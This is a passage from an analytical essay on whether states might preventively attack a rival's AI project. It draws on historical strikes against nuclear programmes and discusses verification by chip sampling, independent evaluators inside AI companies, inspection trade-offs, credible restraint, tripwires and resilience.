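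Stokes finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, although it does not dominate China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. A government with these views has little reason to bomb an American data centre today. However, Delaney notes that if the sceptics are wrong about language models, an American breakthrough could take China by surprise. China might then have to decide how to respond without having seriously prepared.

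### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered how to stop China from building an atomic bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

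American planners also studied military options against China's nuclear program. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He added that an attack might miss facilities the United States didn't know about, and even a successful one would delay China by only a few years. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

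American intelligence had found the test site, but in late August analysts thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year because they believed China didn't yet have enough plutonium. China's bomb used enriched uranium instead. A rival that counts an AI project's chips could make the same kind of mistake if the project had found another way to reach its goal.

Israel was less patient, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack, but Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not start a war in response. After losing this visible target, Iraq expanded its efforts to build a bomb in secret. Inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner without the attack.

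Syria kept its reactor secret from the start and had been building it in the desert for years before Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the inside in 2007. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September. Israel kept quiet about the raid and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it.

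The two Israeli raids show that a preventive attack can succeed without starting a larger war. But each raid targeted a single crucial building, and neither Iraq nor Syria could respond with nuclear weapons. An AI project can move to other chips, and the two most likely targets are both nuclear powers.

States have been more cautious when the target already had nuclear weapons. After Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. The Soviet Union did not attack, though it could have destroyed much of China's small arsenal. The United States never bombed North Korea's nuclear programme either. Around 2010 it reportedly tried to sabotage the programme with malware similar to Stuxnet, but failed because it could not reach the isolated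 computers that ran the programme.

A nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers at their bases. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But in both cases the two sides were already at war, so the attacker did not risk starting one. A lagging state that attacked an AI project in peacetime would risk starting a war. By the rule for waiting, even a small chance of nuclear war could make attacking now worse than facing the finished capability.

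AI could weaken this restraint in a way that a rival's nuclear programme usually would not. If China attacked an American data centre today, China's nuclear weapons would give the United States a strong reason to limit its response. If American AI could later find and destroy those weapons, China would lose that protection. A lagging state that expected to lose its deterrent this way would have to attack while the deterrent still worked, or give up the option of attacking.

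## What could reduce the fear of a secretly built lead?

Four kinds of remedy could make a lagging state more willing to wait. Openness would make a secret lead more likely to be detected. Restraint would change what the lagging state believes about its rival's intentions. Plans to block or undo a fait accompli would reduce what the rival could gain from one. Resilience would make the shift in power smaller. All four can fail, and some could add to the fear.

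### What would a rival need to check?

Patell and Guest divide verification into checking two claims. The first is that the AI systems a rival knows about could not, or would not, help threaten its survival. The second is that there are no highly capable systems the rival doesn't know about.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre by sampling its chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for forbidden work. An inspector who picked 300 chips at random, and could tell what each had been doing, would find at least one of the 1,000 with a probability of

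1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Checking a random sample of chips could make it very hard to hide a large training run at an inspected site. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a thousand H100s about eight years, and finishing sooner would require more chips. Sampling would be worse at catching people who used a finished model for secret research, which might need far fewer chips. A sample with a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of a thousand secretly used chips would have only a 26 per cent chance if 100 were used.

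The difficult part is telling what a chip has been doing, and Patell and Guest describe the technology for this as relatively nascent. Some engineers propose building limits into the chips themselves, but they think this might take several more years to develop. Checks on the models also have a weakness, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can cheaply undo that training. A rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model since the inspection.

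Inspectors can't find a secret site by sampling. To rule one out, they would have to account for most of the advanced chips in the country. Huawei's campus at Horinger uses only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips the company has sold, so an inspector who checked every machine there would still have to account for the rest.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Outside evaluators could help with the first claim because they can study models that a company has not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

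In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. The six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements, each with a defined scope, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The evaluators can publish their conclusions, but not everything they see. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI can also remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

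METR is allowed to reveal whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The earlier terms were weaker, because they gave Anthropic the right to block the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's account of its own risks under those terms. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to trust that it would not use its right to block the review.

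The published conclusions can be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign government would want to know about that possibility, though it would have learned of it 16 weeks late.

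A rival government would learn much less from a METR report about the size of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival would need compute and training information to measure a lead. A suspicious government could also treat each gap in a METR report as a sign of something alarming.

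SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but weaker reasons to ignore what METR publishes, because its staff could publicly object if Anthropic shut them out.

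A Chinese official would probably have other doubts. METR is an American organisation, and its reports concern catastrophic risks such as a loss of control over AI. It could honestly report that a model posed little such risk even if the model gave the American armed forces a decisive advantage. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also wouldn't know about a classified project elsewhere.

### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

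A government with nothing to hide could answer these doubts by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this. They point out that arming is not inherently hard to observe, because a state can always open its territory to inspectors. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, a suspected state cannot prove its innocence.

Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspectors may learn more than whether a state is arming. A visit to a military base can also show how to attack it. Their model has a watcher and a suspect, like Debs and Monteiro's, but the suspect can choose to admit inspectors. The watcher offers better terms in return for a promise not to arm, and withdraws them if it catches the suspect cheating. Such a deal has to meet two requirements:

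- Transparency: the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that the suspect won't try it.
- Security: the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own arms, than keep the deal.

The following numbers are invented. Everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the total is 10. A conflict today would leave the watcher with 6 and the suspect with 2. A suspect that finished its new arms would be sure of getting 9. The project reduces the suspect's payoff by 0.1 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The watcher's spies alone would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a year's work.

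With these numbers, Coe and Vaynman's formulas imply that a deal needs a detection probability of at least 56 per cent a year, so the watcher's spies are not enough. Inspectors could raise the probability to that level, but what they learned might also help the watcher against the suspect in a conflict. The table shows what happens as this side effect grows.

| Gain to the watcher in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to prevent cheating | Highest detection that is still safe for the suspect |
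|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 54% |

Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible in the first row, where inspectors learn nothing else of military use, no matter how valuable the forbidden arms would be. In the last row no deal is possible, because any inspection good enough to reassure the watcher would also tempt it to attack.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq, which gives them a different answer to Lake's puzzle about why Saddam obstructed inspectors when he had no weapons. Iraq mostly blocked visits to places that also protected Saddam. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found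 no evidence for the popular theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

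The United States and the Soviet Union got around this problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, but their own government then realised it couldn't let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive sites. The treaty instead allowed limited inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the details of other missiles made there.

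Coe and Vaynman's theory rests largely on what officials wrote and said, and they may invoke secrecy for other reasons. Soviet leaders, for example, eventually concluded that their generals had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The trade-off is real, but some states that complained about it may have exaggerated it.

### Can AI inspections avoid the trade-off?

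Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that the trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and located near other secrets. The trade-off is fairly mild for computing power. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships, and rivals can already see them from space. Inspectors could count the chips without revealing much that would help an attacker, as long as they did not also learn how the site protected its networks.

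Algorithms are hard to inspect because they are small, easy to copy, and the same ones companies use for ordinary products. An inspector who learned a better way to train models could take it home and use it, whereas someone who saw inside a missile factory would still have to build one. Inspection could therefore help a rival catch up, which the leading state might fear as much as an attack. If most recent progress has come from algorithms, as Kaplan argues, inspectors could verify only the less important part of a lead.

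An AI version of the missile sensor might reveal only one fact, for example that a site had not carried out a training run above an agreed size. But as algorithms improved, a state could make better models with the same computing power, so the limit would have to fall.

Another possibility is a neutral monitor that could see everything but would report only whether the state was keeping the agreement. Evaluators such as METR already do something similar when they see secret evidence and publish their conclusions. However, as Coe and Vaynman note, both governments would have to trust the monitor to report cheating and to keep the other side's spies out. Any government has reason to worry about spies, because the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

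The two states could also make violations easier to spot by accepting a broader ban. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, but only at great cost to their economies. A cap on every large AI training run would similarly spare inspectors from working out what each run was for. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*, almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military ones without losing the civilian benefits. AI companies expect those benefits to be enormous, so a broad cap would be hard to agree on.

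### Promises a rival could believe

Even a rival that could see the whole project might fear what the leading state would do with it. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They use four signalling games to study how a state could convince others of its restraint.

In each game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

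Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive attack. If the leading state used its advantage, the rival would lose 100, an aggressive leading state would gain 50, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival attacks if it thinks the leading state is more than 20 per cent likely to use its advantage.

A promise that requires no sacrifice doesn't change the rival's estimate, because both kinds of government would make it. A sacrifice doesn't change it either if the government loses the same amount whatever it does later. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid a loss of 20 and later gain 50. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Making the sacrifice in instalments doesn't solve this problem.

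A penalty can work if the government incurs it only when it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government has no reason to use its advantage, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces.

Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a government's reputation would be enough to deter it from breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no way to punish a state that had become so powerful. A more concrete option is a deposit, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But a state with a decisive advantage might accept the loss of the chips or take them back by force.

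Governments also change, so a rival might attack even if it believed the present government's intentions. In the example, it would do so if it thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive before its AI was ready. To solve this problem, a penalty would have to be big enough to restrain any likely successor, not just the present government.

Restraint looks more practical if the rival is only moderately worried. If the rival put the danger at 30 per cent, measures that brought its estimate below 20 would be enough, and they might have to hold only until it caught up. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, and the Pentagon could stop using a status that hides some secret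 programmes from all but a few members of Congress. Such steps might slow an aggressive president, but they could also alarm other governments by making them think that AI weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could not be used to attack first, such as missiles that disable themselves when they enter an adversary's airspace. A rival wouldn't have to trust anyone's intentions if it knew that all the weapons worked this way, but it would still have to verify that there were no others.

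### Tripwires and reversal

Altman advises governments worried about faits accomplis to focus on deterring and reversing them rather than on defence. He thinks the best tool is often a tripwire, a force that is too small to win a battle but that an attacker would have to fight. His example is West Berlin, where the Soviet army could easily have defeated the small American, British and French garrisons, but only by starting a war with all three countries.

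Colas (2022) notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that most territorial faits accomplis since 1990 have taken places without a garrison. This fits Altman's advice but doesn't prove that garrisons deter such seizures because, as Colas recognises, governments tend to station troops in places they value. Altman also warns that deploying a tripwire force can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli. He thinks Japan, which has no troops on the Senkakus, is gradually losing its chance to send some as China grows stronger.

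Tripwires could limit what a state gains by using a hidden lead. A state whose AI could blind its adversary's radar might be tempted to seize an empty island, but it would hesitate if it had to kill soldiers there first. A tripwire would not protect a country against an attacker that could destroy its nuclear forces and did not fear a wider war.

Inspectors could help guard against a secretly built AI lead, much as troops stationed in an invader's path help guard against a land grab. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that wants to shut inspectors out before it arms has to do so openly, so the country monitoring it knows at once. Evaluators inside an AI company could likewise raise the alarm if the company or its government expelled them. This would work only if the secret project needed that company's models or chips.

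Colas, drawing on Altman's research, reports that a fait accompli often fails if it meets a vigorous military response while still under way. He also suggests broadening the dispute. For instance, the United States could issue fewer visas to Chinese students if China expanded further in the South China Sea. Governments could threaten similar penalties against a state that used an AI lead to take territory.

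Rivals could do much less about the lead itself, because a state can withdraw its army from an island but can't make its researchers forget how they trained a model. Rivals might still be able to undo the physical results, such as a new network of undersea sensors, if they found them in time.

### Making a lead matter less

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for AI advances that nobody can reliably prevent or predict. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

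Some proposals draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Once each side could survive a first strike and still retaliate, it had less reason to fear a surprise attack and less to gain from launching one. The equivalent for AI might include spare data centres, better-protected power supplies, and military networks that keep working after a successful hack.

The worked example of secret arming lets us compare making a lead less decisive with making it more visible. In that example, an attack destroys 0.2 and a secret project costs 0.1. The table shows how likely detection must be to keep the peace.

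| What the lagging state would lose | Detection probability needed for peace |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.20 or less | none |

An intelligence service that can find a project but often can't tell what it is for is given an illustrative detection probability of 38 per cent. From there, peace could be reached in two ways. The service could raise that probability to 78 per cent, or the lagging state could cut its possible loss by more than half. Both are difficult, but the second would bring a safer peace, because a state facing only a small danger has no reason to attack even when it can see nothing. If the danger is visible but still large, peace still depends on a threat of attack.

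Another advantage of resilience is that a lagging state can work on it alone. It can protect its submarines and repair its software without admitting inspectors or trusting anyone's promises, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off doesn't arise.

But Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States, which is probably the leading state. If it made its data centres impossible to sabotage while its rival's nuclear forces remained as vulnerable as before, the rival would lose its means of stopping an American project and gain no safety in return. A rival that saw these protections being built might attack before they were ready.

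To calm its rival, the leading state would have to let the rival become resilient too, and perhaps help it do so. There is some precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. A state leading in AI could similarly give up plans for a complete missile shield, or publish the flaws its AI found in widely used software so that everyone could fix them. It would then lose some of the advantages it had hoped to gain from its lead.
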